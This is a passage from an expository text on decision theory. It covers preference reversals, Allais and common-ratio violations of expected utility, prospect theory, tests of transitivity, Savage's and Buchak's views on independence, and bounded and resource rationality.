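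To avoid both errors, Loomes and Pogrebna asked the same questions repeatedly and used a range of sums. In their first experiment, 101 participants chose eight times between a 0.3 chance of £40 and a 0.7 chance of £15. They also chose four times between each bet and each of nine sure sums, from £4 to £12. Loomes and Pogrebna used the number of times a person took each bet to estimate the sum at which she would take it half the time. This gave them a cash value for the bet without asking her for a price.

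For only 10 people, the bet they usually chose had the lower cash value. Nine of them reversed in the usual direction, but none by more than £1.50. In a second experiment, with 184 participants and bets of a 0.25 chance of £50 and a 0.8 chance of £12, there were 13 such people, 12 of whom reversed in the usual direction. Some people may therefore have mildly cyclic preferences of the kind regret theory allows, but far too few to account for the usual rate of reversals.

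Participants in the second experiment also valued each bet directly four times, by moving a slider that always started at zero. Loomes and Pogrebna avoided any mention of prices or selling, mixed these questions in with the choices, and used BDM to reward accurate answers. Based on each person's median valuation, the same people now made 117 reversals in the usual direction and one in the other. Of these, 85 were strong reversals by people who had chosen the P-bet all eight times. Regret theory, which Loomes had helped to invent, cannot explain any of those 85.

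The average direct valuation of the $-bet was £18.32, compared with £6.55 when its value was inferred from choices. For the P-bet, the figures were £8.87 and £8.18. This supports the finding that people overprice the $-bet, but not the finding that they underprice the P-bet. Tversky and colleagues avoided BDM but did not reward accurate pricing, while Loomes and Pogrebna rewarded accuracy but had to use BDM to do so. Since each experiment avoids the other's weakness and both point to the prices as the source of the reversal, the main failure is very probably one of procedure invariance.

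### Why payoffs count for more in a price

Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by *scale compatibility*. People give a feature of an option more weight when it is in the same units as their answer. Since the price and the prize are both in dollars, the prize counts for more in pricing than in choosing.

They express this in a *contingent weighting* model, so called because the weights depend on the task. A person scores a bet with a probability p of winning x as

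log p + α log x

where α is the weight on the payoff relative to the probability. This ranks bets in the same order as p × x^α. The model allows α to be larger in pricing than in choosing.

The P-bet (a 0.97 chance of $4) and the $-bet (a 0.31 chance of $16) score equally when 0.97 × 4^α = 0.31 × 16^α. Dividing both sides by 0.31 × 4^α gives 4^α = 3.13, so α is about 0.82. Below that weight the P-bet scores higher, and above it the $-bet does. With a weight of 0.5 in choice, the person scores the bets as someone with square-root utility would, so she chooses the P-bet. With a weight of 1 in pricing, she scores them as someone who values every dollar equally would, so she prices the $-bet higher. Expected utility theory does not allow a person's attitude to risk to change depending on whether she is choosing or pricing.

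Scale compatibility implies that reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic describes an experiment with Dale Griffin and Tversky that used prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant meals. Reversals fell from 41% with money prizes to 24%. The drop supports scale compatibility, but the remaining reversals suggest that matching units are not the only cause.

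The explanation also implies that the pattern of reversals should change if people answer in probabilities instead of prices. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested this with 60 participants and several pairs of bets, including a 0.70 chance of $12 and a 0.25 chance of $40. When participants priced the bets in cash, 48% made the usual reversal on this pair and 7% made the opposite one. When they instead named an equally good probability of winning $80 for each bet, the figures were 22% and 15%. Collins and James report that Butler and Loomes found a larger change in 2007 with a similar pair, where the usual reversals fell from 50% to 5% and the opposite ones rose from 1% to 18%.

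A competing explanation predicts the same change. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that people are often unsure what a bet is worth and pick from a range of answers that are not obviously wrong. A cash price for the $-bet, a 0.25 chance of $40, can be anything up to $40, while a price for the P-bet, a 0.70 chance of $12, cannot sensibly exceed $12. When people instead state an equally good chance of winning $80, the P-bet has the wider range, because its answer could reasonably be anything up to 0.70, while the limit for the $-bet is 0.25. The results therefore show that the units of the answer matter, but not that people shift their attention towards whatever is in the same units.

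Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, looked for that shift by tracking the eyes of 24 people as they made 100 choices and 100 bids, one of which was paid out for real. Participants chose between each pair of bets twice. When the two bets had equal expected values, participants chose the P-bet both times but priced the $-bet higher in 37% of cases. They made the opposite reversal in less than 1%.

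When choosing, participants looked at the probability of the left-hand bet an average of 4.3 times and at the amount 3.9 times. When bidding on a single bet in the same position, they looked at the probability 6.1 times and at the amount 6.7 times. The differences are small but in the direction that scale compatibility predicts. Kim and colleagues also estimated the payoff weight from participants' answers, which averaged 0.77 in choice and 1.03 in bidding. For two bets with the same expected value, the order of preference switches at a weight of 1, so these averages predict the reversal.

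They do not predict its size, though. One pair offered an 84% chance of $20 or a 24% chance of $70. With a payoff weight of 1.03, the $-bet is worth only about 70 cents more than the P-bet in the model. Yet across pairs where participants had chosen the P-bet twice, they bid an average of $10.37 more for the $-bet. Some of this gap may come from anchoring, which Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1971. People may start from the prize when they price a bet and adjust downwards too little, which would inflate the price of a $-bet much more than that of a P-bet.

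The eye movements may also be a result of the weighting rather than its cause. Kim and colleagues suggest testing this by making people look equally at probabilities and amounts and seeing whether they reverse less. Looking longer at a number does not always mean giving it more weight. In an earlier experiment they describe, Johnson, Payne and Bettman presented probabilities as awkward fractions such as 399/456. People spent more of their time on the probabilities and reversed more often.

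### What noise can and cannot produce

People might have one transitive ranking but express it unreliably. Collins and James tested a precise version of this idea, a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy in which people have ordinary expected utilities but choose the better option only with some probability, and their prices vary in a related way. Collins and James estimated each participant's attitude to risk and degree of randomness, then calculated how often that participant should reverse under the model.

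With cash prices, the model predicted reversals in the usual direction in 20.6% of cases and in the opposite direction in 20.3%. The actual rates were 45.0% and 2.7%. Noise of this kind produces many reversals, but not such a large imbalance between the two directions.

The model did better in a task where participants started with a sum of money and named the chance of winning a prize that would be just as good. It predicted 22.9% usual reversals and 9.6% opposite ones, and the observed rates were 17.0% and 10.3%. These rates are weak evidence of which kind is more common, because the design made only the usual reversal possible in four of the five pairs and only the opposite one in the fifth. But the total reversal rate was much lower than with cash prices, and Collins and James conclude that the units of the answer and random choice together explain the reversals.

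Fewer reversals did not mean better decisions. Participants also had to value options for which the correct answer was obvious, such as $12 for certain. Not counting errors of a cent or a percentage point, 17% of participants got both such questions wrong when they answered in money, and 30% did when they answered in probabilities. People's answers to two kinds of question can agree because they make similar mistakes in both.

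Other kinds of noise can make one direction of reversal more common than the other. Braga's random pricing is one example, and O'Donoghue and colleagues suggested another, in which prices are noisier than choices.

Neither possibility fits Loomes and Pogrebna's results. Of the 117 people who made the usual reversal in direct valuation, 102 had chosen the P-bet all eight times, and their median valuations still favoured the $-bet. Unequal noise could weaken the preference in their valuations, but it should not reverse their typical answer. They were not naming amounts at random either. Random amounts between zero and £50 would have a standard deviation of about £14, compared with £2.89 for the typical participant's four valuations of the $-bet.

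Participants were also consistent across bets, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the values they put on one $-bet and the other. But the correlation between their direct valuations of a $-bet and the values estimated from their choices was only 0.17. The results also count against a model by Johnson and Busemeyer (2005), in which people find a price by imagining a series of choices between the bet and different sums. If people priced bets that way, those whose choices favoured the $-bet most should also have priced it highest relative to the P-bet, but the correlation between these two measures was 0.005.

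## Violations in direct choices between gambles

People also violate expected utility theory in experiments that involve only choices. Inflated prices explain most bid-choice reversals, but they can't explain these violations, because the participants don't price the gambles. Most of these experiments test the independence axiom, and fewer test transitivity.

### Allais's problem

Maurice Allais published his best-known test of independence in 1953, with enormous prizes. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave 72 people a version with more ordinary sums in Israeli pounds:

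| | Safer option | Riskier option | Took the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 82% |
| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 17% |

A majority (61%) took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. To see why no utility function fits these answers, set the utility of nothing at 0. Taking the safer option in the first choice then implies

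u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500)

The left side is now the expected utility of the safer option in the second choice, and the right side is that of the riskier one. Anyone who takes the certain 2,400 should therefore also take the 34% chance of 2,400, whatever her attitude to risk. The first choice differs from the second only in adding a 66% chance of 2,400 to both options. Economists call this a common consequence, and independence requires people to ignore it.

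The respondents were students and university faculty, and the money was imaginary. The sums were large for them, since a typical family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. Kahneman and Tversky varied the order of the problems and the position of the options, and found essentially the same pattern in Stockholm and Michigan. They knew that imaginary choices might mislead, but thought the alternatives had serious flaws too. Field data allow only crude tests, and laboratory bets usually involve small stakes and many repetitions of similar problems. Their method assumes that people know roughly how they would choose with real money.

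### The common-ratio problem

Another of Allais's problems needs only two simple choices. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The first preference implies

u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000)

and the second implies

0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first line. The second choice is the same as the first except that both chances of winning are divided by four, so their ratio stays the same.

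The effect also occurs with prizes other than money. Most people (78%) preferred a one-week tour of England for certain to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances were reduced to 10% for the one-week tour and 5% for the three-week tour, 67% preferred the three-week tour.

The violation also occurs when neither prize is certain. 86% of people chose a 90% chance of 3,000 over a 45% chance of 6,000. But when the choice was between a 0.2% chance of 3,000 and a 0.1% chance of 6,000, 73% chose the chance of 6,000.

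When Kahneman and Tversky turned the prizes into losses, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for certain. This suggests that people do not simply like certainty. It seems to make gains more attractive and losses more unpleasant.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain these choices. It replaces utility with a value function v, which applies to gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now. Each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than equal gains. The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight π(p). A gamble with a chance p of x and a chance q of y, and otherwise nothing, has the value

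V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

(A slightly different formula applies when every outcome is a gain or every outcome is a loss.)

Decision weights are distinct from beliefs, so a person may know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and still give that chance a weight below 0.5 when choosing. People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to larger ones, but they give certainty its full weight of 1. As a result, an increase from 80% to 100% affects choices much more than an increase from 20% to 25%.

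For example, suppose v(x) = x^0.8 and the weights for 20%, 25% and 80% are 0.256, 0.293 and 0.676. The certain 3,000 then has a value of about 605, compared with 515 for the 80% chance of 4,000. In the second choice, the 20% chance of 4,000 has a value of about 195, compared with 177 for the 25% chance of 3,000. In both cases, most people chose the option with the higher value.

The reference point explains a different kind of inconsistency. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that they had received 1,000 and could have either another 500 or an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the 500. They told a second group that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% gambled. Including the initial amount, both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

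Weights of this kind can also lead someone to prefer a gamble that is worse in every respect. The 1979 theory avoids this by assuming that people discard such gambles when they notice them. Tversky and Kahneman revised the theory in 1992 so that an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the gamble's other outcomes, which solves the problem more directly. They never meant the theory as advice. In 1979 they described some of its implications as "normatively unacceptable" and expected people to correct their inconsistencies once they noticed them.

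### How large a change can noise produce?

People make mistakes in simple choices too, and mistakes can change the size of a majority. In the Boltzmann choice model, a person chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[EU(A) − EU(B)]))

where β sets how reliably she picks the option with the higher expected utility. If 80% of choices favour the certain 3,000, then β times the utility gap is the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the gap by four, which leaves 0.35. The model then predicts that 59% will still take the safer option.

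A fall from 80% to 59% would therefore be compatible with expected utility theory, but Kahneman and Tversky observed a fall to 35%. If errors only weaken a preference, they can bring the share of a person's choices that match it closer to half, but not below half.

The same model does even worse in Allais's problem. The difference in expected utility is 0.34u(2,400) − 0.33u(2,500) in both choices, so the percentages should not change, but they fell from 82% to 17%.

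These calculations treat the group as one noisy person, but its members differ in their tastes and their reliability. If each member follows the Boltzmann model with her own utilities and β, an 80% majority can shrink to about 56%, but no further. The extreme case is a group in which 88% of people take the safer option 91% of the time and the rest never take it.

A mixed group can produce a reversal when the majority is smaller. Suppose 70 out of 100 people take the safer option 91% of the time, and the other 30 always want the larger prize. The safer option then gets 64% of the first choices and 45% of the second, although everyone has stable preferences that satisfy independence. A reversed majority is convincing evidence against independence only if the original majority was large, roughly above 70%.

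Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, defend the reversed majority as a test because it works under many models of noise. They also point out that even a weakened majority can violate the theory, depending on the source of the noise. Suppose a person's taste for risk varies from day to day, but she applies that day's utilities without error. On any day when she would take the certain 3,000, she would also take the 25% chance of 3,000. The two percentages should then be equal, so a fall from 80% to 59% would violate the theory.

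### Testing the effect with valuations

Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and their colleagues tried to avoid relying on majorities in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). With the earlier numbers, their method would involve two questions:

- What certain sum would be as good as an 80% chance of 4,000?
- What prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000?

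Under expected utility theory, the two answers are the same, because both satisfy u(m) = 0.8u(4,000). Someone with the usual pattern of choices should answer less than 3,000 to the first question and more than 3,000 to the second.

In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic tendency of this kind. The same participants also made ordinary paired choices, where noise could produce the common-ratio effect even among people whose valuations showed no underlying preference for it.

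Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can distort valuations as well. Suppose a person has square-root utility and a gamble has an expected utility of 50, so it is worth as much to her as a certain 2,500. If she misjudges that utility by 10 in either direction, she will answer 3,600 or 1,600, an average of 2,600. In the second question, she would receive the prize only a quarter of the time, so the same error shifts the utility of her answer by 40. She will answer 8,100 or 100, an average of 4,100. The averages differ even though her preferences satisfy independence.

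The bias in this example would create a common-ratio effect rather than hide one, so it does not explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But errors of other sizes could push the averages in either direction. Counting how many people give the larger answer to each question avoids this problem, but it relies on assumptions about how a person's errors in the two questions are related. The null result is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence.

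*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2023) contains the largest collection of paired choices, with 143 designs and 14,909 observations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid found that the majority choice reverses in the usual direction in 41% of these designs and in the opposite direction in 7%. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%. Some of the reversals in the 143 designs probably started from small majorities, and mixed tastes could explain those. But mixed tastes don't obviously explain why so many more of the reversals went in the usual direction.

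The gap between the two datasets may largely reflect which gambles the researchers picked. If one option is much better than the other, people will choose it both times, whatever their attitude to certainty. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a hypothetical person who follows prospect theory would choose for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. She showed the common-ratio effect in only 383 (10.5%). Earlier experimenters mostly used gambles with fairly similar expected values, where the effect is easiest to find. That is sensible for testing whether people ever violate independence, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they do.

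### Replications in other countries and designs

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated most of the 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports that 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems replicated, although with somewhat weaker effects, so the original results were evidently not specific to Israeli students in the 1970s.

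But replicating the original problems does not show whether different problems would give the same result. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments on the common-consequence problem and called the effect "fragile". It is more likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the highest one, and when participants see each gamble as a simple list of probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky's version had all of these features, with a middle prize of 2,400 and a highest prize of 2,500. In some other designs, the effect tends to run in the opposite direction.

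A reversed Allais effect still violates independence and so contradicts expected utility theory, but it casts doubt on the idea that a simple attraction to certainty explains everything. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) covered a wide range of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility theory can explain. According to *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Honda and Sun, 2026), the most common pattern in that work combined the usual common-ratio preference with a reversed common-consequence preference for some of the gambles, which the usual explanation does not predict. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues had found no systematic common-ratio preference in 2024.

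Honda and Sun describe another violation that prospect theory has trouble explaining. A person might prefer a gamble with equal 5% chances of $100 and $200 to one with a 10% chance of $150, when both pay nothing the other 90% of the time. If both pay $90 instead of nothing, she might prefer the gamble with $150. She takes risks when a bad outcome is likely anyway and becomes cautious when she is sure to do fairly well. In standard prospect theory, raising the worst outcome from nothing to $90 does not change the probabilities or the ranking of the outcomes, so the decision weights stay the same.

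### Do people have cyclic preferences?

The evidence against transitivity is much weaker. The classic experiment, reported in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, which made neighbouring chances hard to tell apart.

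He expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, since the chances of winning looked almost equal. The difference in chances is obvious between the first and last gambles, so he expected people to choose between those two by the chances. Someone who does both will prefer each gamble to the next one down the list but prefer the last to the first.

Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and continued with the eight who seemed prone to such cycles. They chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, and for most of them, the majority choices formed a cycle. Because Tversky had selected these students, the experiment could show that some people have cyclic preferences, but not how common such preferences are. Even the first conclusion may be too strong. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne argued in 1985 that Tversky's statistical test was flawed,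 and that a correct one gave clear evidence of cyclic preferences in only one of the eight students.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). If a person's tastes vary, her majority choices can form a cycle even though her preferences are never cyclic on any one occasion. Suppose she ranks three gambles A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

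Any transitive ranking satisfies at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So however often she switches between transitive rankings, the percentages of the time she makes each of these choices can add up to at most 200%. If she made each choice 80% of the time, the total would be 240%, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce.

Regenwetter and his colleagues applied limits of this kind to Tversky's data and to many later studies, and found that most of the supposed cycles fell within those limits. They also ran a new experiment in which 18 people faced updated versions of Tversky's gambles, again making each choice 20 times. Mixtures of transitive rankings fitted the choices of nearly all of these people.

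Passing this test does not prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person who held one cycle half the time and the opposite cycle the other half would choose each gamble 50% of the time in every pair, and would pass easily. The test also assumes that the percentages remain stable across the experiment and that one answer does not influence the next. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist, has criticised these assumptions and prefers to look at whole patterns of answers. Even so, there is little support for the claim that many people have stable cyclic preferences. When Loomes and Pogrebna had participants make the same choices repeatedly, only a few seemed to have cycles of the kind regret theory predicts.

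People's choices may still fail to fit one stable ranking. Honda and Sun report that Dembo and colleagues (2025) separated different violations of expected utility theory by asking people to divide budgets among three possible outcomes. For the vast majority, failures of independence were less important than failures to follow any consistent ranking or to take the better chance of more money. These latter failures could easily result from inattention or changeable tastes in a difficult task, but they are still a problem for anyone who wants to infer a fixed ranking from people's choices.

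### Savage changes his mind

Violating independence might be a mistake, or the axiom might be wrong. The statistician Leonard Savage had to face this question because an axiom closely related to independence was central to his theory of rational choice. When he first saw Allais's problem, he gave the usual answers, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes how he rewrote the problem as a lottery with 100 tickets:

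| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If one of tickets 12–100 comes up, his decision makes no difference in either choice. If one of tickets 1–11 comes up, Gambles 1 and 3 pay the same, and so do Gambles 2 and 4. He therefore concluded that the two choices should have the same answer. He decided he would rather have $500,000 than ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still found his original answers attractive but regarded the change as correcting an error.

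The table makes it very hard to say why tickets 12–100 should matter. Allais thought they did, because they determine whether the $500,000 is certain.

### Buchak's defence of caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed this thought into a full theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In expected utility theory, a person's utilities represent what she wants, and her probabilities represent what she believes. Buchak argues that this leaves out how the person weighs the worst possible outcome against the chance of a better one. In her view, two people who agree on the value and probability of every outcome may reasonably differ about how much a guarantee is worth.

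She represents this attitude with a function r, which applies to the probability of getting at least a certain amount. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

The gamble is sure to give at least the worst outcome, so the utility of that outcome counts in full. Each improvement on it is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p, the person gives the chance of doing better less weight than expected utility theory does, which makes her cautious in a way that the shape of her utility function does not capture.

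Take r(p) = p² and square-root utility, scaled so that $500,000 has a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of 2.24. The gambles then have these values:

- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.24 = 0.992
- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.012
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2.24 = 0.022

She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage originally did. Buchak would say that Savage's table does not prove these preferences irrational. Comparing the gambles ticket by ticket assumes that only each ticket's payoff matters, but a guarantee is a feature of the whole gamble.

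Her critics reply that such a person will sometimes pay to remove an option when she makes decisions in stages. Suppose she holds Gamble 1 and will first learn whether her ticket is one of 12–100. If it is, she receives $500,000. If not, she can keep the $500,000 or exchange it for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. By her own standard the exchange is worth (10/11)² × 2.24 = 1.85, so she will accept, which turns Gamble 1 into Gamble 2, the gamble she likes less. If she foresees this, she will pay up to about $7,500 in advance to stop anyone from making the offer. Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay to remove an option in a case like this.

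People sometimes have good reasons to restrict what they can do later, even if paying to avoid a choice looks odd. She could also save the money by planning to refuse the exchange and sticking to her plan. To rule this out, critics have to assume that only the options still available should count, which also supported the money pumps against cyclic preferences. People who find that assumption obvious should find the objection powerful, but anyone who thinks a rational person can follow through on a plan has much less reason to give up Buchak's theory.

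Even if Buchak is right, her theory does not justify everything people do in these experiments. Kahneman and Tversky gave 141 people a game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing. Anyone who reached the second stage would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. People had to choose between these before the game began. Overall, this is a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. In the one-stage version, 65% of people had chosen the 4,000, but in the two-stage version, 78% chose the 3,000. Buchak's theory gives the same answer for both versions when people choose in advance, because the overall probabilities are the same. People seem to have ignored the first stage and responded to the certainty in the second.

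### Showing people the axiom

If people who violate independence are making a mistake by their own standards, they should want to correct it once they understand the axiom. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Students answered Allais's problem, read an argument against their answer, and could then change it. Those who had violated the axiom read a version of Savage's reasoning, and those who had obeyed it read a version of Allais's.

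Most of the students who had violated the axiom continued to do so. In a second experiment, students read and rated both arguments before choosing, and Savage's argument did not persuade them either. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply fail to notice the inconsistency. But a short written argument may not be enough for people to understand an unfamiliar principle, and some students may have been reluctant to admit that their first answer was wrong.

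Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reversed the order in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first presented several axioms, including independence and transitivity, as rules in plain language. Participants could select the rules they wanted their decisions to follow, and these selections could affect their payment. They could also select rules that required the opposite of the axioms, which helped identify people who would agree to anything. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, the experimenters pointed this out and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

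Most participants wanted to follow the axioms, and far fewer selected the opposite rules. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed the choices more often than they dropped the rule. For those who changed their choices, it is reasonable to call the original choice a mistake, since they had endorsed the rule before they violated it and could have dropped it afterwards.

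The two experiments are compatible. Slovic and Tversky's students had not endorsed independence before someone used it to criticise their choices, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had selected the rule themselves. People may also find a rule more attractive in the abstract than when they see its consequences, and pointing out a conflict may suggest that they ought to resolve it. Even so, some participants dropped the rule or left the conflict unresolved. The same choice can therefore be a mistake for one person and a considered preference for another, and the choice alone does not show which.

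## Bounded rationality and resource rationality defined

Someone may accept every axiom of expected utility theory and still lack the time or computing ability to follow them. The economist Herbert Simon thought this was normal for any complex choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he explained that to maximise expected utility, a person has to specify every outcome that each option might have, rank all these outcomes consistently and attach a probability to each. He knew of no evidence that people do this or could do it.

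Chess shows the scale of the problem, even though it has no dice or hidden information. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need more than 30 million years. In each of two positions from the middle of a game, Simon found that he could examine fewer than 100 lines by looking for a good move instead of the best one. The player picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and tries another move if one of those replies spoils the plan.

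Simon later used the term *bounded rationality* for the view that we should study and judge decisions in light of people's limited time, information and computing power. The term now covers several quite different ideas.

### Satisficing

Simon proposed a procedure that he named *satisficing* in 1956. A person sets an aspiration level, the least she would be satisfied with, then examines the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If the first offer is $16,000, she accepts it without finding out whether the next buyer would have paid $25,000.

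A person's aspiration level rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she finds few, so she usually ends up choosing something. She can also respond to scarcity by looking for options she had not considered. Simon thought that more persistent people would rely more on searching and less on lowering their standards.

Satisficing does not require complete preferences. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without being able to say how much extra salary would make up for a bad climate. She can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three.

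Her choices are then weaker evidence of her preferences than they would be if she were maximising. If two jobs are both satisfactory, she takes whichever she looks at first. An observer who sees her take job A on one occasion and job B on another might conclude that her preferences had reversed, when only the order of the advertisements had changed.

### Optimising with search costs

Economists have often treated limited information as another cost in the calculation. George Stigler did this in 1961 for shoppers, who must spend time visiting shops to compare prices. In his model, a shopper keeps looking until the expected saving from another visit is less than the cost of the visit.

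Suppose the person selling the house receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and each day of waiting costs her $200. If she has an offer of $18,000, the next one has a one-in-five chance of being higher, and if it is higher, the average difference is $1,000. Waiting another day therefore gains her $200 on average, which is exactly what it costs. She should accept the first offer above $18,000.

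An observer would see the optimiser take the first offer above a threshold, just as a satisficer does, but she sets the threshold differently. To calculate it, she needs to know the cost of waiting and the whole distribution of offers. Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a similar problem in an appendix, and remarked that the seller would need almost complete information about future offers to use it. He expected real sellers to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as they saw what offers came in, which he called "a more bumbling kind of rationality".

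Calculating when to stop also takes time and mental effort. If she has to work out whether that calculation is worth doing, she faces a third problem that is no easier than the first two.

### Ecological rationality

In his 1956 paper, Simon shifted his focus from the chooser to the chooser's environment. He described a simple creature that wanders about until it sees food and then heads straight for it. Suppose there is food at one spot in 10,000, and each move brings 1,000 new spots into view. The chance of seeing no food in 100 moves is then about 1 in 22,000. If each move revealed only ten new spots, the chance would be about 90%, and a creature following the same rule would usually starve.

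The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed this into the theory of *ecological rationality*, on which simple rules succeed when they fit the structure of the environment. One of their rules, take-the-best, is for comparing two things on a single measure, such as the size of two cities. A person checks the most reliable clue first, perhaps whether either city is a capital. If the cities differ on it, she goes with that clue and ignores the rest. Otherwise she moves on to the next clue.

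Suppose the best way to combine three clues is to give them 4, 2 and 1 points. Take-the-best then always agrees with the full calculation, because the second and third clues together cannot outweigh the first. If the right weights are 4, 3 and 2, the rule goes wrong whenever the first clue favours one city and the second and third favour the other.

A simple rule may even do better than a complicated one. Someone who estimates a dozen weights from a handful of examples will partly be fitting chance features of those examples, and her predictions about new cases will be worse for it. Unlimited time would not solve this problem without more examples, so saving effort is not the only reason to use a simple rule.

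### Bounded optimality

In computer science, Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfect rationality is an inadequate goal for artificial intelligence because no real machine can achieve it. They proposed looking instead for the program that makes the best use of a given machine in a given environment. Such a program is *bounded-optimal*, meaning that no other program the machine could run would do better in that environment.

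This standard applies to the program, and a good program can produce bad acts. Suppose a machine has one minute to handle a long queue of decisions. Program A takes one second per decision and gets 80% right. Program B takes five seconds and gets 95% right. In a minute, A makes 60 decisions and gets 48 right on average, while B makes 12 and gets about 11 right. Program A is better, although it makes mistakes that B would have avoided. If decisions arrive only once every ten seconds, B is better.

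It also deals with the problem that deciding how much to think itself takes thought. A designer can do the optimising in advance, so the machine only has to run the resulting program. Any time the program takes to decide how long to think counts as part of its running time.

Some program always meets the standard, at least if the number of possible programs is finite, but the computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that finding it is usually intractable. He also notes that a program is optimal only relative to the problems the agent can expect to face, and it is not obvious how to decide which problems those are. Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which they think may be more robust and tractable. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, once the problems are large enough, it would do at least as well on a machine some fixed number of times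 faster as the best program does on the original machine.

### The formula for resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to human minds. In principle, the resource-rational mind is the one that would give a person the most expected utility over her whole life, out of all the minds her brain could support. To make this manageable, they divide life into episodes and look for the best method of making a single decision or judgement:

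h* = argmax [ E(u(result)) − E(cost(t_h, ρ, λ)) ], over all h in H_B

"Argmax" means the h for which the expression in brackets is largest. The other terms are:

- h is a heuristic, which here means any method of reaching a decision, and h* is the best one.
- H_B is the set of heuristics that brain B can carry out. A method that requires more working memory than people have is not in the set.
- u(result) is the utility of the decision or belief that the heuristic produces.
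- t_h is the time the heuristic takes.
- ρ (rho) is the amount of mental resources, such as attention, that it occupies during that time.
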